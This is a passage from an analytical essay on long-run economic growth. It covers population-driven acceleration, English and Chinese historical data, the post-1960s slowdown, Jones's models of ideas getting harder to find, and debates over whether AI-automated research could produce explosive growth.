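Australia is an apparent exception. *Hyperbolic Illusion of the Mid-Holocene Turning Point* (2013) fits a hyperbolic curve to 10,000 years of Australian radiocarbon data and finds no sudden change 5,000 years ago, where earlier researchers had seen one. If the curve is right, growth accelerated smoothly on a continent without farming. But the decay of older remains can alone produce a rising curve. The finding also fits Kremer's theory poorly, because he expected population density to barely increase in a region with so few people to come up with ideas.

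Even the growth rates are disputed. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* questions archaeologists' methods for estimating them, because the estimates for prehistoric groups differ so much from those for recent ones. Part of the problem is that an average over thousands of years hides shorter swings. A group that grows 1% a year for 70 years and then loses half its members in a famine has an average growth rate of about zero.

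### China's population

China has some of the best early population records and has always had a large share of the world's population. Christiano thinks its population series is the only one in Garfinkel's review that could count as evidence by itself. But he thinks the series is consistent with smooth acceleration once he averages out the short-term swings and allows for a reasonable amount of noise.

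Population in China rose and fell so much that it is hard to tell whether underlying growth was accelerating before 1500. A few centuries of peace or war can change the average growth rate more than a slow acceleration would. Garfinkel's main finding is that the best-grounded data are at least weakly in tension with steady proportional acceleration. This finding needs a formal comparison with realistic shocks before it can be treated as strong evidence.

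The atlas makes poor use of the Chinese evidence. Guinnane cites an argument that McEvedy and Jones ignored reasonable Chinese sources from which they could have worked backwards. The atlas also shows the populations of China and European Russia both growing by one-third in the 15th century, which looks more like an assumption about the period than two separate estimates. Better use of the Chinese records could improve the estimate of world population in 1 CE more than work on most other regions.

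### England since 1250

England has much better data than the world as a whole, but only from the 13th century onwards. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published estimates of British output per person back to 1270. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) describes these estimates as showing slow but steady growth from the start. This means that income per person was rising before 1500, but it doesn't show that growth was accelerating.

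Higher income doesn't have to mean better technology, because the Black Death left more land for each survivor. Bouscasse and colleagues separate the two effects with a simple relation, in which all the quantities are logarithms:

real wage = constant + productivity − α × number of workers

Here α measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land. They estimate α at 0.70 from the plague, by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s. At that value, halving the population raises wages by 62% if productivity stays the same.

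The raw data already suggest that English productivity improved little between 1300 and 1630. Between 1300 and 1450, the population halved and real wages rose a great deal. Population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved much, the same number of people would have earned more. In the full model, productivity growth is zero until 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The version Bouscasse and colleagues published in 2025 also dates the start of growth to 1600.

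Productivity growth did not rise before 1500 in this series, but slow growth could have gone unnoticed. In the simplest version of the model, the estimate of growth before 1600 ranges from about −1% to 2% per decade. Over 350 years, that allows anything from a 30% fall in productivity to a doubling. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of only 0.4% per decade, well within the range.

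The method also can't detect a change in growth before 1500. It allows one change in 1810 and another between 1550 and 1800, so it applies one average rate to everything earlier. The estimated level of productivity is nearly flat over those earlier centuries, which makes a large hidden acceleration unlikely, but 1600 is only the best date between 1550 and 1800.

Other estimates for England differ widely. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, productivity was no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162% between 1500 and 1850, while Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 96% for the whole economy. If estimates differ this much for the best-documented country, the data probably can't show a small change in world growth before 1500.

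### France since 1280

In the series that Roodman used, French income per person rose 26% during the 14th century, so there was growth before 1500, at least for a time.

That rise came with the plague and is little evidence of acceleration in total output. Although the survivors became better off, total output fell if the French population shrank by more than a fifth over the century, and historians usually put the losses higher. The well-documented part of the French series, like the English data, begins only a few generations before the Black Death, so its first two centuries mostly cover a collapse in population and the start of a recovery.

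## Why has world growth not sped up since the 1960s?

World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s, faster than in any other decade on record. Growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth in the Fallout from Iran War* (2026). In 2025 it was 3.5%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, Khaleej Times reports. Growth is still very fast by historical standards, but it stopped accelerating about sixty years ago.

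### Output, population and income since 1950

The table splits the growth of world output into population growth and growth in output per person. Output comes from Roodman's series and population from United Nations estimates. The last column is output growth minus population growth.

| Period | World output, % a year | Population, % a year | Income per person, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
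| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Population growth peaked at nearly 2.3% in 1963, partly because births in China rebounded after the famine of 1959 to 1961, and is now about 0.85%. This fall explains only part of the slowdown in output growth. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, output growth fell by 1.9 percentage points, and slower population growth accounts for only 0.2 of them. By the 2010s income growth had partly recovered, and slower population growth explained more than half of the remaining gap.

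Catching up explains much of the swing in income growth. Countries can grow quickly by copying existing technology, but only until they get near the technological frontier. Jones and Romer report that Japan grew by 6.5% a year between 1950 and 1980, and China by 8.2% between 1980 and 2004. Argentina, the fastest-growing country between 1870 and 1913, grew by less than 2.5% a year. The boom of the 1960s combined unsustainable rates of population growth, the highest on record, with rapid but temporary catch-up in Japan and Western Europe.

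Growth in income per person at the frontier had more or less levelled off by the early twentieth century, decades before world output growth peaked. In the United States, the usual stand-in for the frontier, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. Jones finds that it grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Within the later period, growth was 2.50% between 1950 and 1973 and 1.93% from 1973 to 2007. Slower productivity growth caused the slowdown in the 1970s, and economists still disagree about why productivity slowed. But these changes are small compared with the acceleration of the nineteenth century.

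Official statistics could be hiding a continued acceleration, since they capture little of the value of free online services. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, counters with evidence from American manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure. Productivity growth there fell from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards, a sharper drop than in private business as a whole. The price of light shows that statistics also missed a lot of progress in the nineteenth century, so they would have to be missing far more now to hide an acceleration.

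### Why more output stopped producing more people

The main explanation for the end of the acceleration is that extra output no longer leads to extra people, which has broken the loop between people and ideas. Parents in richer countries have fewer children, so economic growth raises incomes instead of population. A tractor can replace the labor of several farmhands but not their ability to come up with ideas.

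Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, because of better food, clean water and medicine. Birth rates follow, often decades later, and in the meantime population grows very fast. Population grew this way after the Second World War, when vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides cut death rates in poor countries before incomes there had risen much. The final burst of population growth therefore depended heavily on new ideas, but less on extra output than the Malthusian model suggests.

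Women worldwide had four children on average in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 today, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The world's population keeps growing because large generations are now of childbearing age and people live longer. The population has already started to shrink in 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan and Russia.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the fall in births:

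- **Child survival.** When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to end up with the family they want.
- **Schooling.** Parents choose fewer but better educated children, as in Galor and Weil's theory.
- **The cost of time.** Raising a child costs more in lost wages, as Kremer argued.
- **Policy and contraception.** Birth control made small families easier to plan, and governments such as China's imposed them. Taxes and benefits may also explain part of Europe's low fertility.

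These causes are hard to separate because incomes, schooling and child survival usually improve together. It matters which ones dominate, since some could reverse more easily than others. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) mentions two ways fertility might recover. Women's status could improve in ways that make it easier to combine work and children. Groups with large families could also become a bigger share of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews have in Israel, where their fertility has been above seven children per woman.

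Population growth could not have accelerated for much longer in any case. Even the European settlers in America, whose numbers doubled about every generation, grew by less than 3% a year, and world population growth had already reached 2.3%. If families had stayed large, growth would have reached this biological limit within a few decades, but it would then have stayed high and fairly steady instead of slowing down.

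### Why incomes kept growing

World population is about five times as large as in 1900. In Kremer's simplest model, where the growth rate is proportional to population, growth should now be about five times as fast. Jones avoids this prediction in his models by assuming that it takes more and more research to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

With the number of researchers, R, in place of the whole population, Jones's equation for new ideas gives

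growth rate of A = α × R / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction gets larger as ideas accumulate, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth stays steady only if R rises as fast as A^(1−φ), which means 1 − φ times as fast as A. If income per person rises in line with ideas, then

growth of income per person = γ × growth in the number of researchers

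where γ is 1/(1 − φ). The American figures for 1960 to 1993, with growth of 1% in productivity and 4% in researchers, make γ about one-quarter. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) uses growth of 1.61% and 4.2%, which gives 0.38.

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time, but not forever, because researchers can't outnumber the population. In the long run, then, population growth determines the rate of economic growth. Jones (2022) stresses in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the United States has been very far from this long run. His later paper divides American growth since the 1950s as follows.

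| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Population growth in countries that produce ideas | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **2.0** |

Jones warns that the individual figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, only 15% of the growth came from the one source that could continue indefinitely. The rest came from changes with a natural limit. For example, American investment in research, software and other intellectual products rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, and average schooling rose by almost a year per decade. The economy also wasted less of the talent of women and minorities, which can add to growth only until none is wasted. White men made up 94% of American doctors,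 lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010.

Better education can't substitute forever for growth in the number of researchers either. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, twenty years of schooling raises each researcher's productivity by a fixed amount. Education would keep raising productivity only if people spent ever more years in school, or if each generation learned more per hour in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

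Roodman's remaining objection is that growth theory produces steady growth only when economists build it in. Jones replies that population growth is natural to build in, because living things reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Some bacteria, for example, double every 20 minutes as long as they have enough nutrients. This explains why a population can grow exponentially, but not why its growth rate should stay constant, and the growth rate of the human population has changed over time.

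Rising research effort is a better answer, though it doesn't explain why several temporary boosts added up to nearly the same growth rate for so long. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades, such as electricity or semiconductors, may have kept growth at 2%. That is plausible, but it makes the steadiness partly a coincidence. Roodman and Jones agree that the steady growth of the past 150 years may be temporary, and differ mainly over what is likely to follow.

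### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones's account depends on research becoming less productive, which Bloom and colleagues measured. They defined research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement divided by the effective number of researchers. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, this ratio would stay constant. They calculated it for the American economy, computer chips, crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms, and found that it fell in almost every case.

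The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From the early 1970s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% growth a year. By the end of the period, sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in the early 1970s, chip density would have been growing by more than 600% a year.

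Yet of all the cases in the study, chips needed the smallest increase in research relative to how much they improved. Chip research grew 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, which is one-fifth of the growth rate of chip density. The table uses estimates that Jones reports to show how much research must increase each time productivity doubles to keep the growth rate the same.

| What improves | φ | Increase in research needed per doubling |
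|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | × 1.15 |
| American economy | about −2 | × 8 |
| Corn and soybean yields | −5 to −6 | × 64 to × 128 |

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word, since it depends on measuring progress in percentages. A researcher who adds the same number of bushels per acre every year contributes a smaller percentage each time, but the job isn't necessarily harder. This objection to the wording is fair, especially for chips, where each researcher added far more transistors in absolute terms than before. For the economy as a whole, however, a φ of about −2 means that even improvements of a fixed absolute size need more research than they used to. Whichever measure is used, the prediction is still that percentage growth will slow if research effort stops rising.

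### What happens when research stops growing?

Suppose productivity is growing by 1% a year, φ is −2, and the number of researchers stops rising today. Productivity growth falls to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. It never reaches zero, because the same number of people keep finding new ideas. But after a hundred years productivity is only 59% higher, compared with 170% if growth had stayed at 1%.

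There are already signs of a slowdown. Jones finds that the growth of research employment fell after 2002, from 3.2% to 2.1% a year in the United States, from 3.7% to 3.1% in the 15 countries that then made up most of the European Union, and from 3.3% to 0.5% in Japan. Productivity growth in American private business fell at about the same time, from 1.1% a year to 0.6%. He offers slower research growth as one possible explanation, but it can explain only part of the drop. With the American figures, his own equation implies that slower research growth would have reduced productivity growth only to about 1.0% after ten years, because each year of slower research growth has a small effect.

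A shrinking population would have a more drastic effect than a constant one. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones assumes that everyone contributes ideas and that population falls by a constant percentage each year. New ideas then arrive so much more slowly over time that the total approaches a limit. In the simplest version of his model,

eventual income = current income × (1 + (1 − φ) × g/η)^(1/(1−φ))

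where g is the current growth rate of income per person and η is the rate at which population falls. If both are 1% a year and φ is −2, this gives 4^(1/3), or 1.59. Income levels off at 59% above today's, which a constant population would reach in a century and then surpass. Jones's range is 60% to 90%, depending on the version of the estimates he uses. Even if ideas were not getting harder to find at all (φ = 1), income would stop at about 2.7 times its present level.

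He calls this the Empty Planet result, after Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson's book on falling fertility. In a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, if a society lets its population shrink for too long, even the best policy may no longer restore growth.

One objection is that a smaller population has more machines and buildings per person, which should raise incomes. Jones replies that this extra capital would wear out faster than the population declined, since capital wears out by at least 3% to 5% a year and population is unlikely to fall by much more than 1%. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that productivity and output can outpace a shrinking population if research has a strong enough effect. But total output could outpace a shrinking population even while falling, if it fell more slowly.

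The United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.3 billion now to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s before it starts to decline. With a γ of one-third, that growth of less than 0.4% a year would support income growth of only about 0.1% a year. Research could still grow much faster for decades if more people in China and India, or more women, become researchers. Women made up 4% of inventors on American patents in 1976 and 12% in 2020. If machines do research, the growth of ideas could also stop depending on population.

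### Has the acceleration paused or ended?

Roodman finds it hard to rule out that the steady growth of recent generations is a temporary deviation, about a century long, from a continuing acceleration. His series includes an earlier long lull in the first millennium CE, when output grew more slowly than in the previous five thousand years before speeding up again. His model has predicted too much growth in recent decades, but its large random shocks allow for long periods of growth below its predictions.

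The fall in fertility seems systematic rather than a matter of bad luck. It has happened in nearly every country that became rich, under very different governments and religions, and hardly any of them have gone back to large families. When a plague or a war reduces output and population, growth can pick up again afterwards because extra output still leads to extra people. The demographic transition removed that connection, which is good reason to think that the old acceleration has ended rather than paused, at least until something else turns extra output into extra researchers.

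This explanation accounts better for why growth did not keep rising than for why it fell. The drop in the 1970s came mostly from slower income growth, and the end of postwar catch-up probably contributed more to it than fertility did. The broken loop also doesn't explain why frontier growth settled near 2%.

Frontier income growth levelled off by the early twentieth century, while the growth of world population and output peaked in the 1960s. These different dates could mean that the acceleration was never a single process. A curve fitted to world output combines population growth, new technology and catch-up by poorer countries, which have since followed different paths. But a single feedback between people and ideas could also produce this sequence, because fertility fell in rich countries from about 1880 and in most poor ones only after 1960. The recent record is strong evidence against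 one growth equation with a fixed B above 0 for all of history, but much weaker evidence on whether growth before the demographic transition was smooth or came in jumps.

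## What would such a trend imply about future growth?

In Roodman's fitted equation, world output becomes infinite around 2047. Nobody in this debate expects that, and Roodman himself points out that it conflicts with the laws of physics. People use roughly 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives about 9,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use doubled whenever output did, it would match the solar energy Earth receives after 13 doublings, which would take about 300 years at 3% growth and 35 years at 30%. Output can grow faster than energy use, so this limit isn't exact, but a growth explosion would have to end eventually.

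It is more useful to ask whether growth could become much faster for a while. In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. If growth starts at the 3.1% that the IMF forecasts for 2026 and B is 0.55, the growth equation gives 30% growth in about 2079. The lowest value of B from Roodman's four versions of the data moves the date to 2093, and the highest moves it to 2072.

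These dates depend on the growth rate starting to rise again now. It stopped rising in the 1960s, and the main explanation is that extra output no longer leads to more people, who would produce more ideas. Any forecast of renewed acceleration therefore has to include another way for extra output to produce more ideas.

### Machines as researchers

Davidson argues that AI could do this. If AI systems could do nearly any job, including research, extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would find more ideas and raise output again. Unlike families, which tend to have fewer children as they get richer, companies can buy more computers as they get richer.

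His second argument is about capital. Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and has capital worth 2.5 years of output. Each unit of capital then produces 0.4 units of output a year, so

growth of capital = 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3%

Normally this growth fades unless the workforce or technology grows too, because each extra machine adds less output without extra workers. If machines can do all the work, output per machine no longer has to fall. If better technology then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this kind and finds that fully automated production, in which machines can make more machines, consistently has dramatic effects.

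Davidson's third argument is that growth has changed so much in the past that we can't rule out another change. In Roodman's data, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation leads to 30% within a few decades. But the first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shortening at that rate, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. It didn't, so the pattern shows that growth can change a great deal but doesn't reliably predict when.

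Economists who forecast growth are far more cautious. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gives these forecasts somewhat less weight because the survey included growth figures only for the twentieth century and had no questions about explosive growth or advanced AI. He also accepts that 30% growth is far outside anything on record. He concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible this century.

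### How strong the loop has to be

AI researchers would speed up progress only if they made new ideas faster than new ideas became harder to find. Ord shows how this works when AI improves its own efficiency. The amount of AI labour, L, is computing power, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, A. That labour then improves A:

L = C × A

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (it equals 1 − φ in Jones's equation). Substituting the first line into the second, keeping computing power fixed and dividing by A gives

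growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with a scale exponent of λ − β. Efficiency grows faster and faster if λ is greater than β, even with no new computers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the condition as a rate of return. Progress accelerates if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. If λ is 1, a doubling of research yields five doublings of efficiency for computer chips, where φ is estimated at 0.8, but only a third of a doubling for the American economy as a whole, where φ is estimated at about −2. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply while the same process faded in most other fields.

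The paper likens efficiency gains to population growth because efficiency gains let the same computers run more AI researchers. If AI became smarter without these gains, the number of researchers would stay fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present the most optimistic recent model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In it, advances in one research field help others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough, but that is a strong assumption. They also calibrated the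 simulation to trends in AI progress from a period when people still did much of the research and companies kept buying more computers.

Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time. If designing, training and testing a better system always takes at least three months, at most four rounds fit into a year. Infinite growth at a finite date would require the time per round to shrink towards zero. Growth could still be very fast, but it would become less explosive once developers could no longer shorten the rounds.

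### Weak links

Charles Jones accepts that automating research could make growth explode, but he expects the acceleration to be slow. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that production depends on its weak links, the essential tasks that improve most slowly. For example, an airline with unlimited free planes would still need crews, runways and air traffic control.

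They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which shows how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output from some tasks can't replace the rest. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
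|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| Work done by thinking | 33% | × 1.2 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 |
| All but a twentieth of the economy | 95% | × 3.6 | × 20 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all cognitive work raises output by less than 20%, a one-off gain equal to about a decade of American growth at its current rate. The last row shows how much the gain depends on σ when nearly everything is automated.

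These are one-off gains. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They run it with two speeds of technical progress:

- If machines keep improving relative to workers at the pace seen in American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth.
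- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

In the slower case, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If people keep their 3%, it eventually falls towards 0.5%, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. Data from the 2020s therefore can't show which will happen.

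The simulation rests on some shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The long-run result is also very sensitive. In the version where the share of work done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at

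Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures the combined strength of the loops. It is 0.95 in the slower case, so population growth of 1% a year eventually leads to economic growth of 19%. If Φ were 0.90, growth would settle at 9%, and above 1 it would explode. Population growth of 1% forever is also hard to square with forecasts of a shrinking population.

Other economists differ at least as much over the near future. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. They also list models, including a 2025 one by the research group Epoch AI, in which automating both production and research can lead to explosive growth.

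Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of this disagreement to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, holds that a real acceleration needs machines to take over the vast majority of weak links. His argument is strong for the next few years, when people will still have to do many tasks, but weaker over several decades, because it then depends on some essential tasks remaining hard to automate.

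### A third jump

If growth has moved in steps, forecasts should extrapolate from those steps rather than from a smooth curve. Hanson estimates how quickly the economy would double after another step if it resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred model, the doubling time became about 250 times shorter with farming and 140 times shorter with industry. He adds a third ratio, of about 150, by comparing the doubling time of the hunting economy with that of maximum animal brain size, which was roughly 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

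With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow almost seven million-fold in a year. In about seven months it would double 13 times, the number of doublings that separate human energy use from the sunlight reaching Earth. Hanson calls this fantastic, but argues that forecasts of farming or industry would have seemed equally fantastic to people living beforehand. He suggests that computers replacing most human labour might make such growth possible. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has put the doubling time at about a month.

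The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is misleading. One of the three ratios behind it compares brains with economic output, and all three use a doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. Doubling that fast would require growth of 11.6% a year, almost four times the current rate. In Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to 4 years.

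The date of the next mode is even less certain than its growth rate, as Hanson acknowledges. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with brain growth gives 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Two transitions are also too few to say how likely a third is. Farming and industry arrived within about 12,000 years. If such transitions happened at random at that average rate per year, the chance of one in the next century would be about 2%. But output doubled 15.5 times in that period, and at 3% growth it will double more than four times in the next hundred years. If we instead use the average rate per doubling, the chance is about 40%. The gap between these figures shows how much the answer depends on what people think causes the transitions, and neither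 figure is a serious forecast.

Garfinkel draws a more cautious conclusion from the same history. He argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change, we have less reason to expect an explosion than the smooth curve suggests. He still grants that a third jump could follow the two earlier ones. His argument removes one reason to expect explosive growth, but it has little bearing on whether machines could do research. Cold Takes similarly argues that a history of separate growth modes would weaken the case for a future explosion without overturning it.

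A renewed feedback loop could also look like a jump in world growth. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. By the time it made up 10% of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it would be adding ten. Growth within that sector could be smooth throughout.

### Collapse or stagnation

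A model that can produce explosive growth can often produce a collapse as well. Roodman ran a simulation in which economic activity uses up natural resources. Output takes off, resources run down, and the economy then shrinks. He takes this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He mentions climate change, nuclear winter and engineered pandemics as possible causes of a large fall.

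The simulation shows what could happen if growth damages something essential, but it isn't a forecast, because it assumes that resources are depleted. The harm depends on how easily other inputs can replace the lost resource. In Roodman's usual type of production function, with natural resources given an exponent of 0.1, losing 90% of them would cut output by only 21%. If resources are a weak link, meaning that other inputs can't easily replace them, the same loss could cut output far more. Weak links therefore make collapse more likely, though people usually treat them only as a reason for slower growth. Jones raises a version of this worry, that someone could misuse powerful AI to attack a critical part of the financial system.

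Johansen and Sornette also treat a fitted explosion date as a sign that growth becomes unstable and changes to a new regime at that point, but their interpretation gives little guidance about how fast the world would grow afterwards.

Stagnation has much better support in recent data. In Jones's models, growth fades as the number of researchers stops rising, and a shrinking population would eventually stop it. The additive model of productivity implies a slower decline. If productivity is now growing by 1% a year and keeps rising by the same amount each year, its growth rate will be 0.5% after a century. Jones and colleagues say that professional forecasts of productivity fit this additive pattern better than an exponential one.

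Roodman says a similar outlook is reasonable for anyone who considers only current conditions. Population growth is slowing, countries that are catching up will run out of technology to copy, and world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. All of these forecasts assume that people will remain the main source of ideas.

### How much weight should the curve get?

Roodman meant his curve to be an "outside view", used alongside detailed knowledge about the economy. He borrowed the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people forecast better when they also consider how similar cases turned out. Someone planning a building project, for example, should look at how late earlier projects finished. But there is only one world economy, so the curve can't provide a base rate drawn from many similar cases.

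Davidson would trust recent growth more for the near future and give the long-run curve more weight over longer periods. That seems sensible as a starting point, but the curve should count for much less once there is direct evidence about what machines can do. It gives almost no guidance about when growth might speed up, because past output data contain no information about when AI will be able to do research. The curve is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that growth must stay at 2 or 3% a year.

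We won't learn much more about future growth from better statistical work on the historical record. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman himself writes that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may not give more insight than verbal debate. If AI accelerates growth, the first evidence will come from data on research, investment and productivity.

### Nordhaus's tests

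William Nordhaus looked for evidence of accelerating growth before the current AI boom. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he modelled an economy in which computers and software gradually replace workers, and asked what it should look like as growth began to accelerate. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, one simulation holds labour constant, makes capital 10% more productive each year, and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25. Growth then speeds up even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

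The evidence contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that American productivity growth was not rising and that the capital stock was not growing rapidly relative to output. Capital's share of income was rising, though slowly. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and published the study in a journal in 2021.

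Newer figures allow a partial repeat:

- **Replacing labour with capital.** Nordhaus's model needs an elasticity above 1. A 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young, which Jones and Tonetti cite, is only 0.4 to 0.5, so this test still fails.
- **Productivity growth.** The evidence for a recent rise in the United States is disputed, and world output shows no acceleration.
- **Capital's share of income.** In American private business, the share was 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. This points towards the singularity more clearly than it did in Nordhaus's original study.
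- **Information capital.** The boom in data centres should increase its share of all capital, which the theory also predicts.
- **Capital relative to output.** This ratio changes slowly. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, raising the ratio by a tenth takes extra capital worth a quarter of a year's output.

The result is a little more favourable to acceleration than in 2015, but the two most important tests, on replacing labour and on productivity, still don't show it. The labour test may be less decisive than Nordhaus thought. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can fully replace people within a task even when different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. An elasticity that was low in past data could therefore rise as firms automate more tasks.

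A rising capital share is ambiguous too, since higher profits or weaker bargaining power among workers can also cause it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators over time, with set rules for grading the strength of each one's evidence. The lab warns that even positive results would not prove that explosive growth is coming.

### AI in the growth figures of 2026

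In early 2026, economists disagreed about whether AI was already raising productivity. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that AI had helped double American productivity growth in 2025. It also quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who said that output in information and communication industries had risen in the third quarter while employment there fell. We would expect that pattern if AI were replacing some work, but a few quarters of data from one group of industries aren't enough to distinguish AI's effect from other causes.

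The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) took the opposite view. It cited a study in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity. It compared AI with personal computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised their work around them. In the 1990s, much of the American productivity gain came from shops that used computers to manage deliveries and stock.

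Building data centres also counts towards GDP, whether or not AI is making anyone more productive. Imported chips and equipment, though, count towards the GDP of the countries that make them.

Construction spending adds to growth only while it is increasing. Davidson's loop instead requires AI that helps produce more goods and ideas, which then pay for still more AI.

World growth of about 3% is no evidence that an explosion has begun. It also counts against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, in which income per person was already growing at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate. It is weaker evidence against Davidson and colleagues' simulation, because its six years start only once AI has fully automated software research.

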